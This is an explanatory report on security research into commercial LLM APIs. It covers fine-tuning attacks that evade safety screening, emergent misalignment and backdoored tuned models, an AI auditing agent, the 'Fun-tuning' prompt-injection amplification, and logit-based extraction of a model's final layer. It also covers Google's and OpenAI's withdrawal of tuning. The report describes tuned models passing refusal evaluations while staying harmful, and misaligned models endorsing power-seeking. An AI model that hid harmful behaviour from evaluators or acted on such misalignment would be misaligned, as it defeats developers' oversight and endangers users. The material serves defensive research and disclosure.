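The obedience set of 2023 had already shown that screening can miss examples that look harmless individually but do harm together. Halawi and colleagues showed this again with an attack on GPT-4. The tuned model complied with 99.4% of the 520 AdvBench requests, compared with 0.6% for the original. It also refused every request in an ordinary safety test, so it would have passed the second check, and filters on its inputs and outputs missed the harm too. The same attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not capable enough for it to work, so the researchers expected such attacks to become more powerful as models improve.

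Halawi and colleagues suggested that companies might let only trusted partners tune models far more capable than the open alternatives, and monitor those partners. OpenAI already restricted GPT-4 tuning to such partners at the time, but two months later it opened GPT-4o tuning to every paying developer, with additional checks. Halawi and colleagues do not attribute any restriction to their disclosure, so none counts as a reported response.

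Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, argued that the weakness is built into any defence that judges examples one at a time. They did not consider their attack the most practical available and thought it would not increase risk in the short term. They published it because they wanted companies to stop relying on defences with known limits.

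### Emergent misalignment

Besides the planned attacks above, narrow training data can damage a model in ways that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to complete programming tasks with insecure code, then asked it open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the training made the model broadly misaligned, meaning that its answers departed from the values its developer had trained into it, even on subjects far from programming.

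Betley and colleagues also tried a control dataset in which the insecure code served an educational purpose, and the effects of that training did not spread to other subjects. Insecure code alone therefore does not seem to cause the spread. The model apparently learned something from the context in which it supplied the code, and a filter that checks each example for harmful text is poorly suited to detecting that difference.

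Egler and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same insecure code for a single epoch through OpenAI's API. They also trained a second version with a backdoor, so that the insecure code appeared only with a trigger phrase. OpenAI accepted both jobs.

OpenAI's evaluation of the finished model may miss emergent misalignment even when it appears without a trigger. An emergently misaligned model differs from a jailbroken one mainly in that it can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. If refusals_v3 measures refusals, as its name suggests, such a model could pass. OpenAI's 13 categories cover kinds of harmful content, and an answer in favour of seizing power might not fall into any of them.

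Later researchers produced the effect outside OpenAI's models and without code, by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A tiny adapter, which is a set of extra weights added to a finished model, was enough to cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that "persona features" in a model control this behavior. On this explanation, a model trained on bad code or bad advice takes on the character of someone who would produce it, and behaves accordingly on other subjects. That would fit the educational control, since a teacher who shows students a security flaw is not a malicious character.

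It may be hard to prevent the damage by adjusting the training process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, which set how large the training adjustments are at each stage. None of the strong runs learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Misalignment also varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong. If that holds up, a company might be able to estimate a job's risk before running it. Other researchers have tried adding a penalty to the training loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. OpenAI's guide to its safety checks mentions neither emergent misalignment nor any attack, so there is no evidence that this research changed them.

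### An agent that investigates the whole job

Egler and colleagues tried to automate the investigation of fine-tuning jobs, because the harm may lie in the dataset as a whole or appear only when someone questions the model in the right way. Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running as an agent that chose its own next steps and used software tools until it had enough evidence. It could read the training examples, get summaries of the whole file, question the original and tuned models side by side, write code, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. It could also rephrase those requests to match patterns it had noticed in the training data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

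The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's API. Eight came from published attacks that basic moderation of the data could not detect. Five came from harmless datasets, some of them deliberately difficult, such as the educational insecure code and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The agent audited each model 20 times, for 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

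With every tool available and a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious audits (90 of 160) at a false-positive rate of 1% (one false alarm in 100). It detected all eight attacks at least some of the time, including the two variants from Halawi and colleagues. Single tools did much worse at the same false-positive rate. The agent caught 23.1% when it could only read the training examples and 19.4% when it had only the 330 requests. It caught 1.4% when it could only question the two models, because it needed the data to choose its questions.

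Some of the auditing agent's false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text did occasionally answer harmful requests, though incoherently, and fine-tuning on even the Alpaca dataset can weaken refusals. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the answers for false medical information. The researchers tried and failed to distract the agent with misleading training examples, but they thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

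### Ten bad jobs in ten thousand

At these rates, most alarms are false when few customers are malicious. If a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are attacks, an agent with a detection rate of 56.2% catches 5.6 of the attacks on average and misses 4.4. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in 19 is genuine.

| Auditor and setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 10 | Honest jobs flagged, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
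|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all tools | 56.2% | 1% | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5.3% |
| One agent, all tools, lower threshold | 60.1% | 5% | 6.0 | 499.5 | 1.2% |
| Eleven agents, two tools | 49.4% | 0% | 4.9 | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold catches, on average, less than half an additional attack and adds 400 false alarms. The last row comes from a variant in which ten agents audit the job separately and an eleventh reviews their work and investigates further, using only the training data and conversations with the two models. Its results look far better, but zero false positives in about a hundred audits of harmless models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 honest customers flagged. The 1% figure is just as uncertain, because it rests on one false alarm and the researchers set the threshold on the same audits they used to measure the result. The hundred audits also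 covered only five models. Ordinary customers' jobs might be easier to clear, or might include kinds of data that confuse the agent in new ways.

Human reviewers could sort out a hundred flagged jobs, so a company might accept the first row if it could afford the staff. An audit with two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, but at a 1% false-positive rate these audits caught malicious jobs only 20.3% of the time. Auditing 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000, and the version with eleven agents would cost at least ten times as much. Some attacks are also small jobs that cost less than an audit. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost at most $0.20.

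Egler and colleagues did not think their agent was ready for commercial use, because attackers could still often evade it. They recommended giving it access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see but a company such as OpenAI can.

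## Google and OpenAI withdraw fine-tuning from their developer platforms (2025–2027)

Google stopped accepting customers' fine-tuning jobs on the Gemini API, its interface for individual developers, in May 2025. OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service a year later and will accept its last job on 6 January 2027. Neither company blamed an attack for the closure, but Google had tightened its service in response to an attack weeks before closing it.

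### Google's fix and Google's withdrawal

Google sells its Gemini models through the Gemini API and through Vertex AI, a platform for businesses. The Gemini API comes with a website, AI Studio, where developers can try out the models. Customers could fine-tune on both platforms, and training was free on the Gemini API.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that attackers could strengthen prompt injections by using the training loss that the Gemini API reported to customers. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. On a benchmark, the strengthened injections succeeded 65% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash, up from about 28% for the originals, and 82% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro, up from about 43%.

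The attacks on OpenAI's service had produced a damaged model for the attacker's own use. This attack could harm other people using the ordinary Gemini models, so a check on the tuned model would have found nothing wrong. Labunets and colleagues described their training jobs as indistinguishable from honest ones. They saw no easy fix, because honest customers need the loss and the training settings to tune a model well.

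The researchers reported the attack to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google deployed a fix in early April 2025. They quote Google as saying it had "constrained the API parameters that they were relying on". Google limited the learning rates a customer could choose and required at least four examples in each batch, so that nobody could match a reported loss to a single input.

Google reportedly made this change in response to the attack, and the evidence for that is unusually good. It changed only settings that the attack needed, and customers could still tune models. Google's explanation is also in its own words, although it appears in the researchers' paper and not in a Google publication.

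Less than two months later, Google removed tuning from the Gemini API altogether. In *Inquiry About the Discontinuation of “Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 Tuning”*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer said they had received an email giving 27 May as the last day of the only model still open to tuning. Google later explained in *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* that the retirement of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 had left the API with no model that supported fine-tuning. It pointed customers to Vertex AI and said it planned to bring the feature back. This was still Google's position when it last updated the page in November 2025.

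The email apparently did not reach everyone. In *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, customers reported that requests to their own tuned models had suddenly started returning errors. One could still see a model trained on 10 April, after Google's fix, in a list but could not run it. Another said a project was down and complained that Google had silently removed the whole function. People replying on the forum recommended Vertex AI, but a developer in *Gemini 1.5 Flash tuning support removed on free tier?* knew of no way to move an existing tuned model there.

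Tuning ended in May because Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001. The retirement does not explain why Google later offered several tunable successors on Vertex AI but none on the Gemini API. The attack is one possible reason. But Google had just repaired the service, which would have been odd if it had already decided the service was too dangerous to keep, unless the repair was only meant to last until the closing date.

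Cost is at least as plausible a reason for the withdrawal as the attack. Google ended a service that offered free training and kept one that charges for it. Moving customers to a business platform might also make abuse easier to trace, so both cost and security could have favored the move. It is unclear whether the attack influenced the decision.

### What customers can still tune on Vertex AI

Google still sells fine-tuning on Vertex AI, which it has since renamed the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In December 2025 Google Cloud offered supervised tuning (training on example answers) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Customers tuning Flash could upload up to 10 million text examples. Google's reliability guarantees did not cover tuning.

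Support for tuning then lagged behind new Gemini models. In spring 2026, a customer whose business ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June, and the customer could not find a Gemini 3 model to tune in its place. In June, another developer posted *Allowlist request*, asking for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a product that conducts live interviews, after running out of improvements to make through prompting.

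By July, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash in its example. Customers can set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate, but not the batch size, one of the settings Google had restricted on the Gemini API. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples.

Supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In the preceding ten days, Google had released three Gemini 4 models to all platform customers without listing tuning as a feature of any of them. Google therefore lets customers tune recent models, but the newest tunable one is smaller and cheaper than its best model.

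Google also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way to score answers instead of a set of correct answers. The model generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the supported models. From Gemini 3 onwards, running a tuned model costs 1.5 times as much as running the original.

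### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI gave its customers more warning than Google had. Its list of retirements, *Deprecations*, sets out three steps for closing fine-tuning. Separately, when OpenAI retires an older model, it also removes that model's fine-tuned versions.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
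| 23 October 2026 | Use of tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | Use of tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini models |

The three dates for new jobs did not move between May and November 2026. The last row shows the main change since the summer. OpenAI had promised that customers could use their tuned models until the base models retired, and in May it had set no retirement date for GPT-4.1. One participant in the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' warning of the retirement, but OpenAI gave three months' warning on 14 October. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for eight days, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

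OpenAI gave three months' notice, half its minimum for generally available models. The company allows itself to give shorter notice when safety or compliance concerns require it, but it did not say that any applied here. The shorter notice also covers the untuned models, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular.

Few models were open to tuning by the end. Developers in the same discussion listed the GPT-4.1 family for supervised tuning and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement tuning. OpenAI seems to have stopped offering GPT-4o for tuning shortly before. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), advertised Microsoft as the only company that would still tune those models from April. After OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini in October, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remained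 of the models the developers had listed.

OpenAI's public documentation did not list any GPT-5 model as tunable. Customers noticed the gap early in 2026, for example in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*. OpenAI then confused some of them by recommending small GPT-5 models as replacements for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano. An April reply, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), explained that customers could send requests to the newer model but could not train it. OpenAI has said that it will add no models to the platform during the closure. It may have let selected customers tune a GPT-5 model in a private trial, which public documentation would not show, but ordinary customers could not.

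### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. Prompting had become "cheaper and faster", so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The email is better evidence than Sawers's commentary, which appeared on the blog of Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing coding agents and so has something to gain if developers give up tuning.

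The claim about instructions fits how OpenAI advertised fine-tuning in 2023, which was mainly as a way to get consistent formats and styles. There is much less reason to fine-tune a model that produces these when asked.

The claim about cost is harder to check, because OpenAI published no comparison. Google's prices give some idea of how the sums work. Suppose a prompt has n tokens and each costs one unit on the ordinary model. If tuning lets the customer cut the prompt by a fraction s, the tuned model charges:

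1.5 × (1 − s) × n

Tuning therefore lowers the input cost only when it shortens the prompt by more than a third. The testers who shortened their prompts by 90% in 2023 would still have saved 85% on input at these rates. But each output token costs 50% more on the tuned model regardless of prompt length, and the customer has to pay for training and repeat it when the base model is retired. As newer models need fewer instructions, tuning can remove less of the prompt and so saves less.

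OpenAI's account did not match some customers' experience. One who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieval (looking up relevant documents and adding them to the request) could not produce a consistent personality. Google's continued investment in tuning also counts against the idea that better models have made it unnecessary. Tuning may still be worthwhile for small, fast models, where Google has concentrated it, and less so for the largest ones.

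### Other explanations for the closure

Low use would be reason enough to close the service, and OpenAI's remark about fewer use cases suggests this was the reason, but the company's last public count dates from April 2024. The best later evidence comes from Microsoft, which reported in February 2026 that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models on its cloud, an average of more than two billion tokens each. Demand on Azure was therefore heavy but came from few customers, and Microsoft thought it worth extending the service for them. If OpenAI's own customers looked similar, closing the service would seriously inconvenience a small number of organisations.

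Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, describing the same split. Voss thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else has stopped and now improves the prompts, tools and tests around the model. OpenAI designed its service for the second group, since customers just uploaded data and didn't run the training themselves. As recently as 2025, though, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning as one of seven lessons for businesses adopting AI, and compared a tuned model to a tailored suit.

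Developers on OpenAI's forum mostly suspected that the company withdrew fine-tuning because of computing costs. In the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one guessed that it was trying to save money. A participant in the longer discussion thought OpenAI had given up on tuning until it had computing power to spare. These are guesses by people with no inside knowledge, and OpenAI's email mentions only what customers pay.

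OpenAI's other decisions that spring make cost, or at least a wish to maintain fewer products, a more convincing explanation than attacks on fine-tuning. Between 24 March and 3 June 2026 it announced the end of its video API, fine-tuning, reusable prompts, a platform for testing models and a tool for building agents. Such attacks cannot explain the other four decisions. The timetable also fits this explanation, because keeping customers' tuned models available requires running their base models, and OpenAI is shutting down the last of those base models eight days after it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs.

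There is some indirect evidence that safety was a motive. OpenAI left its GPT-5 models out of public fine-tuning and monitored them more strictly, particularly for biological and chemical risks. A customer who could train away a model's refusals would undermine part of that protection. OpenAI's screening had also missed several published attacks, so the company had reason to withhold fine-tuning.

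OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning does not look like a response to danger. The company let active customers continue for eight months, including any who had already found a way around its filters. It shut out new customers first, which would deter a new attacker but is also the usual way to wind down a product. The notice and the quoted parts of the email do not mention an attack, abuse or safety. The closure followed nearly three years of published attacks, but no source connects them to it. OpenAI's commercial explanation is credible and may be complete. Safety is more likely to have influenced the earlier decision not to offer GPT-5 tuning publicly, which OpenAI's notice does not explain.

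### Who still offers tuning

Developers will be able to fine-tune OpenAI's models for longer on Microsoft Foundry, Azure's AI platform. Microsoft allowed existing customers to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and promised to keep the tuned models running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, it would allow training until it retired the base model and keep tuned versions running for another year. Customers who need a tuned GPT-4.1 after January can therefore probably get one from Microsoft, if their training data and the finished model pass its checks.

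Developers who want to fine-tune Claude do so through Amazon Bedrock. Sawers listed it among the remaining fine-tuning services in May 2026 but did not say whether it covered any model newer than Claude 3 Haiku.

| Provider | What customers can tune | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Recent Gemini Flash models and some open-weight models | Tuned Gemini models from Gemini 3 on cost 1.5 times the base price to run |
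| Microsoft Foundry | The GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-4o for existing customers | Each model's retirement dates |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude, with Claude 3 Haiku the model announced in 2024 | Runs on Amazon's managed service |
| The customer's own machines | Any open-weight model | Hardware, expertise and the model's licence |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so fine-tuning one does not depend on a seller's plans. Customers without suitable machines can pay a cloud service to run the training. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes such a service for models such as Llama 3.1. Customers can change all the weights or train only a small adapter, which costs less and needs less data. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a service that runs training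 jobs on open-weight models and lets customers design the training themselves.

Like Google, Microsoft and Amazon, a company that sells fine-tuning for open-weight models can reject a training file or end its service, but a customer it turns away can download the model and train it elsewhere.

### What researchers lose

Much of what is publicly known about fine-tuning and safety in commercial models comes from research that used OpenAI's service. Qi and colleagues used it for the ten-example study, Zhan and Pelrine and their colleagues for the early work on GPT-4, and Halawi and colleagues for the attack that got past OpenAI's checks. Egler and colleagues used it to train all 13 models for their auditing agent.

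OpenAI shut down tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models in October 2026 and will shut down tuned GPT-4o models in January 2027. Outsiders never had the weights of these models, so researchers who doubt a published result will be able to read the training data, if it was released, but not test the model trained on it. Microsoft's shutdown dates are later, so anyone who can retrain the models on its platform will have a little more time.

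The restrictions will most hinder tests of how the danger of fine-tuning attacks changes as models become more capable. Halawi and colleagues expected attacks like theirs to become more powerful as models improved, and testing this requires repeating the attack on stronger models. Researchers can do so with open-weight models and Google's Flash models, but ordinary customers cannot tune the best models from OpenAI or Google. To find out how easily fine-tuning would remove GPT-5.5's refusals, a researcher would have to work at OpenAI or get special access from it.

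Research on how the damage happens will be hindered less, and may even benefit. OpenAI's customers could compare a tuned model's answers with the original's, but they could not examine the internal activity of either model. Much of the later work on emergent misalignment already uses open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can examine before and after training. OpenAI's own researchers could do this with its models and will still be able to tune them after January 2027, but outsiders will then have no public way to check their findings on the same models.

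## Log-probabilities, logit bias and the extraction of a model's final layer (2024)

In December 2023, researchers privately told Google and OpenAI that a customer could combine two API features, logprobs and logit bias, to measure a model's hidden dimension and copy its last layer. By early March 2024, both companies had changed how their APIs handled these features. Carlini and colleagues published the attack that month and wrote that the companies had made the changes because of it.

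### Why logits reveal a model's width

A model's network reduces a text to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Every hidden vector in a given model has the same length, known as the hidden dimension or the model's width. In LLaMA 7B it is 4,096.

The final layer turns the hidden vector into logits. It has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, with one weight for each number in the hidden vector. The model multiplies each weight in a row by the matching hidden number, and the sum is that token's logit. If W is the whole table of weights and g is the hidden vector, the logits are:

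z = W × g

LLaMA 7B therefore computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently. To illustrate this, the table gives the weights of a much smaller model, with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of 4, and its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden vector (3, −1) |
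|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| your | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| that | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In every row, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for prompt A minus the logit for prompt B. For "that", 2 × 1 − (−2) = 4. The logits for any other prompt would also be some combination of A's and B's, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. Each set of four logits is a point in four-dimensional space, but all the points this model can produce lie on one plane. A customer who saw only the logits could work out that the points span two dimensions, and so that the model's width is 2.

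With thousands of prompts, the customer can find the dimension by computing singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors spreads in each independent direction. For the three columns of logits above, they are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is 2. A fourth prompt would add another zero. The number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the hidden dimension, and it equals the hidden dimension once the customer has sent enough varied prompts.

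Because computers round numbers, singular values that should be zero come out slightly above zero. If the last logit for prompt C were 4.01 instead of 4, the third singular value would be about 0.002, still more than 2,000 times smaller than the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the sharpest drop in the list of singular values. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. As they sent more prompts, the number of sizeable singular values grew, then levelled off at about 2,048.

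For five of six open-weight models, the method found the width to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768. The model behaves as if its width were 757, because the other 11 directions are too small to matter at its usual numerical precision.

### How a bias exposed the hidden logits

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI returned logprobs for at most five tokens at a time, a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, but it calculated them after adding the customer's logit bias, so a customer could choose which five tokens to see.

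The earlier example, "So long and thanks for", shows why this mattered. Suppose an API returns only the two highest logprobs. Without a bias, the customer sees −0.81 for "all" and −1.11 for "the", and nothing for "that". With a bias of 2 on "that", the customer sees −0.93 for "that" and −1.23 for "all". Since the bias is known, the customer can subtract it:

−0.93 − (−1.23) − 2 = −1.70

This equals the gap between the original logits of "that" and "all" (−0.5 − 1.2), so the customer has learned the score of a token that the API was not supposed to show. If the API had calculated its logprobs before adding the bias, it would have returned the same two values as before, and the customer would have learned nothing new.

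Each request returns five values, but one serves as the reference point, so only four are new. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, a full set of logits for one prompt would take about 25,000 requests. Measuring the width takes fewer requests than copying the layer, because the customer needs the logits of only slightly more tokens than the hidden dimension, rather than the whole vocabulary.

### What the attack recovered and what it cost

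Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width in every case.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
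| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers copied the final layer of only Ada and Babbage, two small GPT-3 models, for a total of $16. One sentence in the paper says the full attack worked on all five models, but the results mark it as not implemented on the other three, "to preserve security of the weights". The cost estimates for those three assume that cost scales with the size of the layer.

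The typical error in the copied weights was about 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. For comparison, random weights gave an error of about 0.02 in the researchers' tests on open-weight models.

Their copies were accurate only up to an unknown mixing of the columns. In the four-token model, doubling the first weight in every row and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so nobody outside the company could tell the two versions apart. The researchers proved that this limit holds for all the common transformer designs, so no attack that sees only outputs can recover the exact weights.

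"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" omits the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. It reports the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had retired them and disclosure would do no harm.

### What the researchers could not copy

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's seven billion, so a competitor who copied it would still lack nearly all of the model.

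The method also cannot extract earlier layers, because it relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers include non-linear steps that destroy the linear structure it uses. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it and did not expect anyone to steal a whole production model this way. They also found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

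The result also mattered because Carlini and colleagues got exact information about a commercial model with ordinary API requests. Earlier attacks worked only on small networks and needed kinds of access that no company offers. The researchers admitted that they, like most others in the field, had considered precise model extraction impractical.

The width is also useful by itself, because it usually rises with the total number of weights, which OpenAI does not disclose. From the logprobs of Ada and Babbage, the researchers could tell which of two common normalisation methods the models used to rescale their hidden vectors. An attacker might use the layer to improve other attacks, or compare it before and after fine-tuning to learn how a company trains its customers' models. The researchers did not test either possibility.

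The researchers left open whether this kind of theft is worse than distillation, which anyone with API access can attempt. A competitor who wants a similar model probably gains more from a large collection of its answers than from 2% of its weights.

### The disclosure and the two companies' changes

The researchers had found the basic method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind models such as ChatGPT. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the standard 90-day period, Google introduced changes. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month.

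According to the researchers, OpenAI and Google both limited customers' ability to use logprobs and logit bias in the same request. The paper reports that OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. Google's change is documented in less detail.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum had relied on a bias of 100 to bring chosen tokens into the list of top logprobs. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, the user reported that since 3 March the bias had still influenced which words the model wrote but no longer changed the logprobs. Someone in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noticed that customers could now request the top 20 logprobs instead of the top five.

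Strong evidence suggests that the attack caused these changes. The researchers say so directly, and they were well placed to know because eight of the thirteen worked at Google DeepMind and one, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had confirmed their results, and the companies made the changes as the disclosure period ended. Both companies also targeted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities that the attack needed.

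Other motives fit less well. OpenAI kept both features, so it was not simply dropping something customers rarely used. It also increased the number of logprobs it returned from five to 20, so stopping competitors from distilling its models was probably not its main aim. A competitor learns more from 20 values than from five and can collect them without logit bias.

In November 2023, *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use logit bias to recover a model's full set of probabilities, in order to reconstruct the hidden prompts behind its answers. Customers' reports suggest that OpenAI's API kept working as before until March 2024. The company therefore seems to have acted when it learned that the probabilities gave away part of the model itself, although the delay may only reflect the time it needed to make the change.

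Both changes are reported responses, like Google's restriction of fine-tuning in 2025. The authors included employees of both companies, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely.

### The defences and what they cost honest customers

OpenAI had other options. Carlini and colleagues considered eight defences, each of which takes something from customers or from the company.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
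|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers lose a tool for steering and constraining output |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | Customers can ban words but cannot make them slightly more or less likely |
| Redesign the last layers | Prevents it | The extra layer is very large, and the company has to build it into a new model |
| Add false dimensions to a finished model | Makes the model look wider than it is | Little effect on answers if the additions are small |
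| Keep bias and logprobs apart | Makes it about ten times more expensive | Customers cannot read the probabilities of tokens they choose |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the copy less accurate | The outputs become less useful as the noise grows |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Hides any width above a set limit | The company has to track every customer's requests |
| Detect suspicious patterns of requests | Uncertain, since attackers have evaded similar detectors | Possible false alarms for heavy users |

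Removing logit bias would have been the simplest solution. Companies that had never offered it, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. But removing it would also have hurt researchers and businesses that use it legitimately to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

The least obvious defence is to add false dimensions. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small extra columns of weights that barely affected its predictions and fed them random noise. An attacker's measurement then showed a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This hides the model's size without changing how the API works, so an honest customer would hardly notice. It would not stop anyone from reconstructing full sets of probabilities, which have other uses.

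Ordinary noise is harder to set at a useful level. Many companies already round their models' weights to save memory, but the researchers found that this did not protect them. They found the same width for LLaMA 7B with its weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. A company would have to add noise on purpose, which would make logprobs less reliable for customers who use them to decide when to send a case to a person.

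A company that limits requests cannot base the limit on the model's true width, because the limit would then reveal the width. An attacker could also divide the work among many accounts, so the company would have to pool all its customers' records to enforce the limit, which would put their privacy at risk.

OpenAI separated logit bias from logprobs after imposing a similar restriction in 2023. The earlier restriction stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, a setting that repeated the prompt in the reply, though each still worked alone. The 2024 restriction was mild, since customers could send logit bias and logprobs together and get a normal answer. OpenAI still describes logit bias on its help pages and has not narrowed its range.

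People who used models to classify text lost the most. In the discussion *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer wanted to follow OpenAI's tutorial on sorting news headlines, but with the probability of every label, including unlikely ones. Others explained that OpenAI had disabled this because the attack relied on it. They suggested restricting the model to a fixed set of answers, or comparing texts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The larger top-20 list made up for some of the loss, since it covers many cases where the labels are few and distinct. One participant complained that logit bias now failed whenever a request also set certain common options. This looks more like a fault than a defence, and nobody offered an explanation from OpenAI.

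### Why the attack became more expensive but not impossible

Logits can still be recovered when an API keeps logit bias and logprobs apart. A customer who applies a bias and sees only which token the model outputs learns that this token's biased score was higher than the others. Enough such comparisons determine the gaps between logits. The researchers needed 0.25 requests per logit with logprobs, and their best method without them needed 3.7, about fifteen times as many.

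They also calculated how much better an attacker could do. If a customer can bias at most 300 tokens, each reply says which of about 300 came out on top, which is at most log₂(300), or 8.2 bits of information. Logits that vary over a range of 100 require a minimum number of requests each, given by:

0.81 + 0.12 × log₂(1/ε)

Here ε is the largest error the attacker will accept. At about 18 bits of precision, which the researchers reached, the minimum is roughly 3 requests per logit. The calculation assumes that all values in the range are equally likely. Real logits are not, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer requests. But under that assumption, the best known method is close to the limit, and the defence does increase the number of requests an attacker needs.

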